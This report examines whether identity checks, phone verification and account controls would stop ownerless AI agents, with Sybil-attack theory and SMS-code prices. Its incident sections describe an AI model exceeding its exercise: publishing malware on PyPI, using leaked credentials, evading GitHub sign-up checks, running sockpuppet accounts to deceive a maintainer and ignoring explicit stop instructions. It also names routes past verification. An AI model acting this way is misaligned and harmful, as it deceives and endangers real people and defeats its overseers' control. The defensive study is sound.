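# Identity checks and account controls as barriers to rogue AI agents

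## What an online account demands and what a rogue agent lacks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model browses websites, runs code, sends messages and works through long tasks without a person approving each step. Nearly every agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who is responsible for what it does. A rogue agent has no principal and acts outside the control of any person or organisation, so nobody is responsible for it. It may have copied itself out of the system where its developer ran it, or whoever started it may have lost track of it.

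Online companies check their account holders in ways that range from a puzzle with distorted letters to a passport scan. An account control is any such check, made before or after the company lets someone use an account. Companies built these controls to stop human spammers and fraudsters. Whether the same controls would stop software with no owner from holding accounts is a newer question, and the answer varies a lot by type of account.

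### What a rogue agent would need accounts for

A rogue agent needs computers to run on. Unless it breaks into other people's machines, it has to rent them, and hosting companies require a customer account and regular payment. The agent could earn money through freelance work, such as writing code or translating text, but freelance platforms also require an account, and the agent needs a payment account to receive and spend its earnings. Signing up for almost any of these accounts starts with an email address.

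The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, includes results from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at getting money and computing power and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

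The 60% success rate was measured on simplified tasks, not against real companies. A simulated identity check has no fraud team to notice a pattern and change the rules. The Institute judged that models released up to October 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but later models are stronger.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard that American federal agencies follow when they check identities online. The current version, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), requires identity services to collect a government identifier, such as a passport number, and recommends adding a name, a date of birth and an address where the applicant can receive messages. It also restricts "person" to natural persons, which leaves out organisations and things. An agent with a principal can supply the principal's details.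 A rogue agent could set up a digital address for itself, but everything else it enters must be false or somebody else's.

### Accounts that depend on other accounts

Services save themselves work by relying on checks that another company has already made. An email provider that requires a phone number relies on the phone company having charged for the number or checked the customer's identity documents. In NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, Temoshok and colleagues also accept evidence from a bank or a mobile operator, because both follow formal procedures to identify their customers. An applicant can then show that the evidence is theirs by reading back a code sent to the phone, reporting the amount of a tiny payment into the bank account, or logging in to an existing account.

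So an agent may need one account before it can open another. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an incident in which the model Mythos 5 needed an email address to open a developer account, a phone number to get the email address, and money to buy the phone number. It was stuck until it found a free email provider that did not block it.

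A little notation shows why one lax provider matters so much. Let $k(A)$ be the cost of passing service A's own checks, and suppose A also demands one account from a list of services that it accepts as evidence. Then the full cost of an account at A is

$$c(A) = k(A) + \min_{B} c(B)$$

where B runs over that list. The minimum is what hurts. If a developer site accepts addresses from ten email providers, and nine of them demand a phone number, the nine add nothing to the cost of an account at the developer site. (If a site demands a phone number and a bank card together, the costs add up instead.) The same formula also shows how one check can protect many services. When every provider on the list relies on phone numbers, anything that makes phone numbers harder to get raises the cost of all the accounts further along. The developer site can also shorten its list, though it then turns away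 honest people who use the provider it dropped.

For an agent that starts with nothing, the first useful account is probably the hardest to get, because the requirements can be circular. A phone number costs money, receiving money requires a payment account, and a payment account requires a phone number and an identity. Cryptocurrency makes this easier because anyone can generate a wallet without applying to a company, but somebody still has to send funds to it.

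### Is this a human, is this human new here, who is responsible?

Account controls check different things, though they can look interchangeable because each is an obstacle on a form. A control that checks one thing well may give the company no information about the others.

A human check tests whether a person is present, as with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. A uniqueness check tests whether this person already holds an account, and it need not reveal who the person is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) discusses a privacy-preserving tool of this kind. An identity check establishes which legal person is responsible, usually from a document and a selfie. The law requires financial firms to run a version of this check, known as "know your customer" (KYC).

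| | At sign-up | During use | At payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a human? | CAPTCHA | Detection of machine-like clicking or typing | Seldom tested |
| Is this human new here? | Limit on accounts per phone number | Search for accounts that share a device | Search for accounts that share a bank account |
| Who is responsible? | Document and selfie | Repeat selfie or video call | Match between the account holder's name and the bank account's |

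Phone verification is a weak uniqueness check, because numbers cost money and most people have only one or two. It is also a weak, indirect identity check where the phone company has registered the buyer.

Only the identity check directly addresses whether an agent has an owner. A CAPTCHA that no AI could solve would stop a rogue agent acting alone, but it would also stop an agent booking a train for a customer who is willing to take responsibility for it. The rogue agent could still get through by paying someone to solve the puzzle.

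The timing of identity checks also matters. At sign-up a company knows almost nothing about the applicant, and every extra demand drives honest customers away. Later it can observe how the account is used and suspend it, so the value of a successful registration to an agent depends on the account lifetime, meaning how long the account works before the service suspends it or its owner recovers it. If a check comes at payout, an agent that fails it has already done the work and loses its wages. Freelance platforms can check at that point, but hosting companies can't, because their customers pay them.

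Identity checks also don't establish who uses an account after it is opened. In the process Temoshok and colleagues describe, once an applicant passes, the service attaches one or more "authenticators" to the account, such as a password or a passkey (a cryptographic key on the user's device). An ordinary login then shows that someone holds the authenticator, but not that the person typing is the one in the passport photo.

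### The Sybil attack

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper from Microsoft Research, proves that uniqueness is hard to establish. Douceur considered networks in which many computers share storage or calculation and stay reliable by giving the same job to several of them. This helps only if those computers are really separate. Douceur distinguished an entity, the actual party, from an identity, the label under which others know it. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities.

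Douceur's model assumes conditions that favor the defender. Every message from an honest entity reaches everyone within a fixed time, and nobody can jam the network or break the cryptography. Each honest entity presents one identity, while a faulty entity may do anything its resources allow. The model has no trusted authority to vouch for identities. It also excludes direct physical links between entities, because such a link would itself identify a distinct party.

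Under those conditions an entity can test newcomers itself or rely on others to vouch for them. Testing means demanding something that one party could not do alone for two identities, such as solving two hard computational puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proved two limits on this:

- If a faulty entity has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant whom the system must admit, it can present ρ identities (rounded down). The test has to be easy enough for the weakest participant, so an attacker with a thousand times as much computing power passes it a thousand times.
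- If the tests do not all happen at the same moment, a single faulty entity can present as many identities as it likes. It passes one test, which frees its resources, and then it passes the next.

Requiring newcomers to be vouched for does not prevent fake identities. If an entity accepts any newcomer for whom *q* accepted identities vouch, a group of faulty entities can create unlimited identities if it has at least *q* members, or if its combined resources match those of *q* minimal participants plus one more for each member of the group. Once the group holds *q* accepted identities, they can vouch for all the others. If the honest entities do not coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can approach them in separate batches of *q* and have each batch vouch for a different identity. With 10,000 honest entities and *q* = 50, the attacker would gain 200 identities.

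Without an authority, a system can ensure that identities are distinct only if all entities have nearly identical resources, all of them test all identities simultaneously, and more entities must vouch for an identity than there are faulty entities in the system. Douceur argued that no large system can meet these conditions.

The theorem does not apply directly to websites, because they are not peer-to-peer networks and can rely on identity documents issued by a central authority. But the point about simultaneous testing applies almost unchanged. People sign up one at a time over years, and solving a CAPTCHA today does not stop someone from solving another tomorrow. Douceur noted one partial solution, which is to test for a resource that the applicant must keep holding. For example, a tester can check storage space by repeatedly asking for samples of the stored data. Re-testing an account's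 phone number every few months works on the same principle.

Douceur also warned about systems that rely on an authority nobody appointed to distinguish identities. One storage system of the time identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on whoever assigned them. A proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have weakened the system. Websites that treat each phone number as a separate person rely on mobile operators in the same way, but operators never agreed to give each person only one number.

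A later review, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, sorted 90 papers and found no general solution. The most common proposal was still to test for resources, which Douceur had shown cannot prevent the attack in practice. Such tests can still be useful, because a company can tolerate fake accounts that cost their creators more than they earn. A uniqueness check does little to stop a rogue agent from getting started, because the agent needs only one account of each kind. The cost per identity becomes an obstacle when the agent needs many accounts to survive suspensions or support copies of itself.

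### How much proof is enough

Where an authority does exist, a service must decide how carefully to match the applicant to the authority's records. NIST defines three identity assurance levels (IAL1 to IAL3) for this, above a baseline with no proofing. It also grades the evidence as "fair", "strong" or "superior". Evidence from a bank or mobile operator can count as fair. Strong evidence carries a facial image or other biometric and comes from an issuer under regular public oversight. Superior evidence also carries a digital signature and comes from an issuer that dealt with the person in an attended session.

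| Level | Evidence | Proof that it belongs to the applicant | Attacks the level targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity proofing | None | None | None |
| IAL1 | One piece, fair or better | Code, tiny payment, login to a linked account, or face comparison | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Stricter versions of these, including a code by post | Also basic falsified evidence, stolen evidence, social engineering |
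| IAL3 | Builds on IAL2 | On-site session with a trained agent, and at least one biometric | Also advanced falsification and theft |

IAL3 requires the applicant to be physically present, so software would have to hire or deceive someone to pass it. IAL2 doesn't require this, and a service can run the check entirely by automation on a device the applicant controls, so a generated face or document might get through. In its revision, NIST (2025) added controls against forged media and against "injection", in which an attacker feeds the service a prepared video in place of the camera's picture. NIST also considers the code sent by post a reasonable deterrent to high-volume attacks, and an agent with no postal address would have to find someone who has one.

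The standard is optional for private companies, and an ordinary free email account requires no identity proofing. The stricter upper levels therefore protect only accounts whose providers choose to apply them or are required by regulators to do something similar.

### Forging, renting, stealing and avoiding

An agent that lacks what a control requires can get past it in four ways. It can forge the evidence, for instance by submitting a generated picture of an identity card. It can rent the real thing by paying someone who has it, such as a freelancer who passes the platform's identity check and then lets the agent work through the account for a share of the earnings. It can steal an account that somebody else opened honestly, perhaps by using a login session that malware copied from the owner's computer. Or it can use a service that doesn't have the control, as Mythos 5 did with its email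 provider.

The routes fail in different ways, so a useful record of attempts would include each route's cost, its success rate and what stopped it. Forgery software competes with detection software, and whichever was improved most recently tends to be ahead. The owner of a stolen account may notice the theft and recover the account.

Renting an identity is the hardest method to detect during the check, because the document is genuine and the face matches it. Temoshok and colleagues list falsified and stolen evidence among the attacks that their levels target, but those descriptions do not mention an owner who willingly lends an identity. The weak point of renting is the lender, whose name is on the account. The lender can keep the money, change the password or go to the police, and an agent that nobody is responsible for cannot take the lender to court.

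## AI agents that tried to open accounts in 2026

RepliBench tests agents against simulated companies. In 2026, two evaluations of hacking skill ended up testing agents against real companies when the agents went onto the live internet and tried to register for accounts. Anthropic disclosed one case in July, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed the other in August. In September, Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security, published a letter whose author claimed to be an AI agent trying to earn money online. All of these agents had owners, which limits what the cases can show about rogue agents, but the agents in the two evaluations dealt with the sign-up pages of companies that did not know a test was under way.

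### Mythos 5 and the PyPI account

Both evaluations used "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the agent in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for staff of the fictional target company to install a package from PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. No package of that name existed, so Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious one and wait for the target to install it. To publish the package, it needed a PyPI account.

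Mythos 5 needed an email address to open the PyPI account. In September Anthropic published a longer analysis, *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, which numbers the agent's actions. Mythos 5 settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69. From about action 85 to action 300 it tried one email provider after another, which led it to look for a phone number from action 300 to 560. It found no free number service that worked. To pay for a number, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and to find cryptocurrency, but this also failed. It finally used a disposable email service whose domain PyPI had not blocked. The package went live around action 1,400, roughly 1,300 actions after the agent first tried to get an email address.

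Phone verification held up here because Mythos 5 had no means of paying for the verification codes that are sold online. PyPI's blocking of email domains failed because it missed one lax provider. PyPI's registration page also had bot protection, which did not keep Mythos 5 out. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that this protection "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it wrote that uploading malware to the real PyPI would not be okay, but it then convinced itself again that everything was simulated.

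The package stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into a live database. Mythos 5 was preparing a second package when its session timed out.

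Anthropic found the incident by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The PyPI account came from a single run. Few of the other runs would have given the model a reason to register anywhere, so this doesn't show that sign-up controls stopped them all. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing as serious beyond the four incidents Anthropic already knew about.

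In July Anthropic leaned towards the explanation that Mythos 5 persisted only because it thought the sign-up pages were fake, but in September it backed away from that view. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the run in isolation, they classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly flagged about 1% during the run. The researchers also reran parts of the transcript with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged this possibility more often but acted much as before. It reliably gave up its original route to the upload only when a line of output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Anthropic has released the transcript and signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a review that will initially run for eight weeks.

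### Fake identities on GitHub

Between 25 and 28 July, while AISI was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks that agents try to break into), some agents began acting against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in a single run.

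In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project on GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's open-source software. Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to a public project, but a maintainer has to accept it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent got around GitHub's sign-up checks and created several accounts by disguising where its connection came from. But the disguise set off an alarm at AISI, whose staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

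Mythos 5 used its second GitHub account to vouch for its first. Willison (2026), a software developer, published extracts from AISI's technical report that describe what happened. Another GitHub user warned publicly that the proposed change contained malware. Mythos 5 denied it, then posted from its second account as a supposedly independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. Its reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes between the posts so that they would not look coordinated. The first account then thanked the second for its verification. This was a small Sybil attack, which a working uniqueness check would at least have hindered.

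The human maintainer stopped the attack by refusing the code, despite the second account, emails under invented names and a hidden instruction aimed at AI coding assistants. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

It is less clear what GitHub's controls did once the accounts existed. After AISI reported the problem, GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service and helped to remove what the agents had left behind. A reader who summarised the technical report in a comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) listed "platform defenses" among the reasons why the agents never completed the exercise. This is weak evidence, and the reader did not specify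 which defenses. However, Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that a single Mythos 5 run created 145 GitHub repositories (project folders) and 33 software releases. If the count is right, GitHub allowed a great deal of activity from an agent that had been running for a few days at most.

### Accounts that one agent left for others

Some of AISI's agents could skip registration by reusing accounts that another agent had created. That agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts. Later agents found and followed the instructions, although AISI was running the agents in separate, isolated sessions. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, also reports that the agents shared credentials and that one wrote rules for the others, including advice on how to avoid exhausting their shared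 request limits.

Account sharing reduces the protection a sign-up control gives. If an account costs $c$ to open and $n$ agents use it, the cost per agent is $c/n$. If a CAPTCHA stops 99 of every 100 agents but the hundredth publishes its password, the other 99 can log in. A uniqueness check does not help either, because it is meant to detect one party with many accounts, and here many agents shared one account.

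Sharing an account also has weaknesses. If GitHub suspends the account, every agent loses it at once. Logins from several unrelated places are suspicious, and GitHub can also read messages that agents post in public. The agents in this case were unusually well placed to cooperate because they were working on the same problem at the same time and searching the same site. Rogue agents with conflicting goals might change the password or use up the account's value.

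### Would an identity check have stopped Mythos 5?

Neither Anthropic nor AISI describes an agent being asked for a passport or a selfie. Anthropic's follow-up tests offer one hint of what might have happened if one had been. Researchers interrupted a copy of the PyPI run at action 81 and asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing if the target might be real. It answered that registering a throwaway account was not itself the harmful act, and that it would abort if it encountered identity verification that looked genuine.

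A promise from Mythos 5 to respect identity checks deserves little weight, because the model's answers did not predict its behavior in simulations of the GitHub incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the task in simulation after adding up to 16 clarifications to the agent's notes that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was live. With more clarifications, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

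The same researchers ran a broader test with 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and Opus 5.5 in none. When they held back, five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical barriers. In one excerpt, Mythos 5 gave up because it could not get an email address and a CAPTCHA kept it from opening a GitHub account.

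Obstacles such as sign-up controls seem to have stopped some models where training had not. But the test can't show how often models would get through real sign-up pages, because another AI model, Opus 5, simulated the outside world and determined how hard each CAPTCHA was. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra got through GitHub's simulated sign-up controls and sometimes approached a maintainer again under a new identity. In the later test, however, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. AISI is sharing the transcripts of the real incident with METR for an independent review.

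### The letter to Bruce Schneier

On 2 September, Schneier published two emails from self-described AI agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first agent signs itself Tenner and claims to be an instance of Claude, Anthropic's model. It had a rented server, a metered budget for running the model, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. Its rules barred it from borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents, defeating identity verification, or claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked.

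Tenner reported that in twenty hours no identity check had blocked it, because other obstacles always came first.

| Obstacle | Where Tenner reported it | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Substack, two domain-name services, and servers of the social networks Mastodon and Lemmy | No |
| Bad reputation of the server's internet address | GitHub, and Hacker News, which hid its posts | Probably not |
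| Age of the account | A Lemmy server that deleted a post from an account under seven days old | Yes |
| Slow payouts | Stripe, PayPal, Gumroad, Upwork, Fiverr | Yes, but identity checks could follow |
| Too little computer memory | Reddit, whose sign-up page needs a full browser | Only if it earned enough for a bigger server |

The deadline is a major reason for the absence of identity checks. Tenner ruled out the payment and freelance companies because their money takes about two days to arrive, and it had only one day. An agent with a month could wait for the money, and would then face whatever checks these companies make before they pay. The rules also gave Tenner a reason to avoid any service that asks for documents. The letter is therefore evidence of which obstacles come first, but it provides little evidence of how well identity checks work.

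Tenner found one place to earn money without an identity check, a market that offers tasks to AI agents. The market advertised about twice as much in rewards as it held in escrow. Tenner could not afford the only task that would pay out in time, which required a stake of $13.27 for a chance at $10.50.

Schneier could not vouch for the author. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an autonomous agent, he replied "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing. That is weak evidence of autonomy, since a person could have steered the agent or asked a model to write the letter. The claim that GitHub turned Tenner away because of its server's address is at least consistent with AISI's incident, in which Mythos 5 got past a similar restriction by disguising its connection.

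Tenner also complained that it identified itself as an AI in everything it posted but got the same refusals as a bot that hides what it is. A check for humans will always treat the two the same way, so being honest doesn't help an agent get past it.

### Agents with operators

Somebody else paid for the computing in all three episodes, so the agents could take hundreds of actions on a single registration without earning anything. Each run in Anthropic's incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A rogue agent would have to pay for that computing time or steal it, and Mythos 5 failed every time it tried to raise money. Slow payouts would also hurt an agent with little money, since a two-day wait would shut down one that could pay for only a day of hosting but hardly affect one that could pay for a month.

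On the other hand, operators also ended these runs. The PyPI session timed out, AISI's staff shut down the GitHub run, and Tenner had a deadline. A rogue agent could let its accounts age for weeks, and nobody would be there to correct it. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% if it had taken three turns since.

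Both evaluations ran without the usual cyber safeguards, which Anthropic describes as intentional in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the PyPI attack. A rogue agent that buys access to a commercial model would face such safeguards, but one using stolen or freely downloadable model weights could run without them.

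The agents in the two evaluations were also easier to catch than a rogue agent might be, because they were attacking people. The GitHub maintainer refused code because it was malicious, and PyPI's security systems presumably removed the package for the same reason. Neither decision required knowing whether a human had opened the account. An ownerless agent that wrote useful software under an invented name would give maintainers and security systems much less reason to act.

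Mythos 5 obtained disposable email, a PyPI account and several GitHub accounts, all free and from services that did not ask for identity documents. It did not get a hosting, freelance or payment account, and it never managed to get a phone number.

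## Phone verification and the market in SMS codes

Mythos 5 spent about 260 actions looking for a phone number, because it needed one to get an email address. Many services text a short code to the applicant's phone, which the applicant must type into the sign-up form. A correct code shows that whoever is filling in the form could get a code sent to that number in the minute or so before it expired, but not that a human is typing, that the applicant owns the phone, or that the applicant will still have the number tomorrow. The phone's owner may have passed the code on. In December 2025 Russia's digital ministry began to drop SMS codes for mobile logins to the state services portal because users were increasingly handing their codes to fraudsters, according to Interfax's *Russian Digital Development Ministry gradually disabling SMS verification for logging into Gosuslugi* (2025).

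Services ask for a phone number because they expect numbers to be scarce. A SIM card costs money, it has to be in a device, and in some countries the buyer must show identification. If a service accepts each number only once, a spammer who wants a thousand accounts needs a thousand numbers.

But this scarcity holds only within one service. A number already used on Facebook can still be used to open accounts on Telegram and Amazon. Anton Dek explains in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the cost of the card by selling codes for popular apps, then profit from selling codes for the others. If a card cost $5 (an invented figure) and the vendor sold 100 codes from it, the card would add five cents to the price of each code.

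### What a code costs

Vendors sell these codes openly, so the market is unusually easy to measure. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues introduced an index that tracks the daily price of an SMS verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. They found 17 vendors and ranked them by web traffic. The busiest had about 16 million visits over three months of 2023, according to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*. The index uses four vendors at a time, and a script collects each one's price and stock for every combination of country and platform.

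The prices below come from data collected between 25 July 2024 and 27 July 2025.

| Country (average across platforms) | Price per code | Platform (average across countries) | Price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Facebook | $0.08 |

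The University of Cambridge lists the $0.08 in the last row as the price for Meta, Facebook's parent company, while bluewin's *What does a bot army cost* lists it as the price for Facebook. All of these are advertised prices. The index weights its averages by stock, so a vendor with many cheap codes pulls the average down.

WhatsApp and Telegram accounts cost more because users can see each other's numbers, so anyone who wants to pass as a local has to buy a local number, and prices follow local demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a Telegram account rose by an average of 12% and that of a WhatsApp account by 15%. Prices for Facebook and Instagram accounts showed no such link to elections. On those platforms, an account registered in one country can post about another country's election without most readers noticing.

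The vendors' lists include cloud hosts, marketplaces, online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, where a rogue agent would want accounts. A code only gets the buyer past the phone check, so an agent that bought one for an online bank would still face the bank's identity check.

For most of these accounts, the agent could also choose its number's country. If a service accepts numbers from every country, the cheapest country sets the agent's cost, just as the cheapest email provider does at the developer site that accepts ten of them. The Japanese price of $4.93 protects a service only if it requires a Japanese number. An American host that accepted only American numbers would raise the price to about $0.26, but it would turn away its foreign customers.

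These are small sums even for an agent with very little money. The index's maintainers put the typical price at around 50 cents, so Tenner's $4.75 would have bought nine codes if a vendor had accepted its cryptocurrency. Mythos 5, which had no means of payment, could not buy any. The price of a code therefore has little bearing on whether phone verification would stop a rogue agent at the very start, but it matters much more once the agent has earned, stolen or received its first few dollars.

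### Cost per working account

Platforms reject many purchased codes. The Cambridge researchers bought verifications for fake American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another.

Much of the gap comes from the difference between virtual and physical SIMs. Dek uses "virtual SIMs" to mean numbers from companies that supply businesses with phone lines for automated calls and texts, or that connect devices such as meters. These numbers are cheap and a customer can buy thousands of them, but they often carry data that identifies the supplier, and many platforms now refuse them. A number on a physical SIM from an ordinary mobile operator is much harder to tell apart from a normal customer's.

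For years, platforms have screened out internet phone numbers and numbers with a history of abuse. In 2022 Trend Micro's *SMS PVA* warned that this would not be enough, because vendors could supply so many real mobile numbers.

If a buyer pays *p* for each code and a fraction *q* of the attempts succeed, the buyer needs 1/*q* attempts on average, and the cost per working account is

$$C = \frac{p}{q}$$

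At the average Facebook price of $0.08, this comes to about $0.38 with a 21% success rate and about $0.09 with a 90% success rate. These results are only illustrative because the price is a worldwide average across vendors, while the success rates are for American accounts from two providers. The more reliable provider may well charge more, but it would still be the cheaper choice unless its price were more than about 4.3 times the other's.

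The formula also leaves out what a failed attempt costs beyond the code itself. Dek notes that some platforms ban the internet address from which a failed registration came. If each failure costs an extra *f*, the formula becomes

$$C = \frac{p + (1-q)f}{q}$$

If replacing a banned address costs $1 (another invented figure), each working account costs about $4.14 at the lower success rate and $0.20 at the higher one. A platform that both rejects virtual numbers and punishes failures can make cheap codes a bad purchase. But a buyer can avoid most of the penalty by switching to physical SIMs, so the supply of physical SIMs is the thing to restrict.

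"Working" here only means that the account passed verification. Facebook might suspend it the next morning, and the agent would then have to pay again.

### Operation SIMCARTEL

Physical SIM cards have to be kept somewhere, so police can seize them. On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia raided a service that rented out phone numbers for registering accounts. The service ran on a SIM farm, a collection of devices called SIM boxes that each hold many SIM cards. CyberScoop reports that the operation, which Europol supported under the name SIMCARTEL, led to seven arrests and the seizure of 1,200 SIM boxes with 40,000 active SIM cards.

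Europol linked the service to more than 49 million accounts. The Latvian State Police's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās* gives an estimate of about 50 million accounts on more than 160 online services, using phone numbers from over 80 countries.

The 49 million accounts average 1,225 for each of the 40,000 active cards. This is an upper bound on what a typical card produced, because the operators must have replaced cards over the life of the service. If each of 160 online services accepted a number once, one card could open at most 160 accounts, and 49 million accounts would have required at least 306,000 cards, nearly eight times as many as the police found. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be lower, since some services let several accounts share a number and the platform supported somewhat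 more than 160 services.

Some of the cards may have belonged to people who rented them out. ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (2025) describes an offer that paid SIM owners to receive codes for other people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol* reports that the numbers were registered to people from over 80 countries. The people registered to the numbers were not the ones using the accounts.

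The known fraud was small relative to the number of accounts. Latvian police counted about 1,500 victims in Latvia and 1,700 in Austria, with losses of nearly €5 million, or roughly ten cents per account. A rogue agent that bought its numbers from this supplier and did honest freelance work would have left no victims, but it would still have lost the supplier because of what other customers did. Its existing accounts would probably have kept working until a service sent a new code to a number the agent could no longer reach.

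It is unclear whether the raid made codes more expensive. The data that Dek and colleagues analysed stop in July 2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of prices before and after October, although the index updates daily. In late December, Malaysiakini's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025) reported the index's prices for Malaysian numbers: $0.05 for X, $0.18 for Facebook, $0.66 for Telegram and $1.42 for WhatsApp. The Facebook and WhatsApp prices were above the worldwide averages in the table and the X and Telegram prices were below them, but comparing one country's prices with a worldwide average doesn't measure the raid's effect. The market was still working ten weeks after the raid, with vendors offering more than 1.7 million verifications for Malaysia alone.

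Other SIM farms were operating in April 2026, when the British security firm Infrawatch identified 94 deployments in 17 countries, connected to 35 mobile operators, according to TechRadar's *SIM-Farm-as-a-Service*. Twenty-four commercial providers sold access to them. Many did not check their customers' identity and accepted cryptocurrency, which would suit a buyer with no legal identity and no bank account. The count suggests that the Latvian service was one of many suppliers. It is not evidence that the market grew back after SIMCARTEL, because some of the farms may already have been running.

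### Rules on SIM cards and SIM farms

Governments have tried to make phone numbers scarcer by regulating who may buy a SIM card, who may own a SIM farm and who may sell registrations. India is also about to regulate how long a SIM must stay with an account. The table shows the position in early December 2026, except for the American entry, which shows the April proposal.

| Country | Measure | Status | Known effect on the market |
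|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Australia | Photo ID rules for SIM cards | In force | The highest prices in the table above, though SIM cards also cost more there |
| Russia | Ban on third-party account registration | In force | Vendors suspended Russian numbers but still sell others |
| United Kingdom | Ban on possessing or supplying SIM farms | In force since about the end of October 2026 | None published so far |
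| India | Limit of nine SIM cards per person | In force since 24 August 2026 | None published so far |
| India | SIM binding for messaging apps | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Too early |
| United States | Stricter customer checks by phone companies | Proposed on 30 April 2026 | Too early |

An SMS code for a Japanese number costs about 19 times as much as one for an American number. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to both photo ID rules and the cost of SIM cards, and the average prices do not separate the two effects. A country that adopted the ID rules but kept its SIM cards cheap might see a much smaller rise in code prices.

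An ID rule also does little about people who lend their numbers. A limit on cards per person addresses this more directly, because it caps how many numbers each lender can supply. Indian operators must now block a person's connections beyond the ninth, or beyond the sixth in Jammu and Kashmir, Assam and the North-East, and had until 30 November to move to real-time checks (Kapoor, 2026, *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections*). Under a limit of nine, a farm with 40,000 Indian cards would need the names of at least 4,445 people. The farm could recruit that many lenders, but any of them might talk to the police or take back their numbers.

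The American proposal, from the telecom regulator, the FCC (2026), is meant to stop illegal calls. Phone companies would have to collect and verify customers' details before activating service, check again when something looked suspicious, and keep the records for four years after a customer left, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026). The rules would cover mobile and internet phone companies as well as traditional ones. The proposed penalties would apply per call, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026). A number that only receives verification codes makes no calls, so the penalties would give phone companies little reason to look for it. Any effect on the price of codes would have to come from the check before activation.

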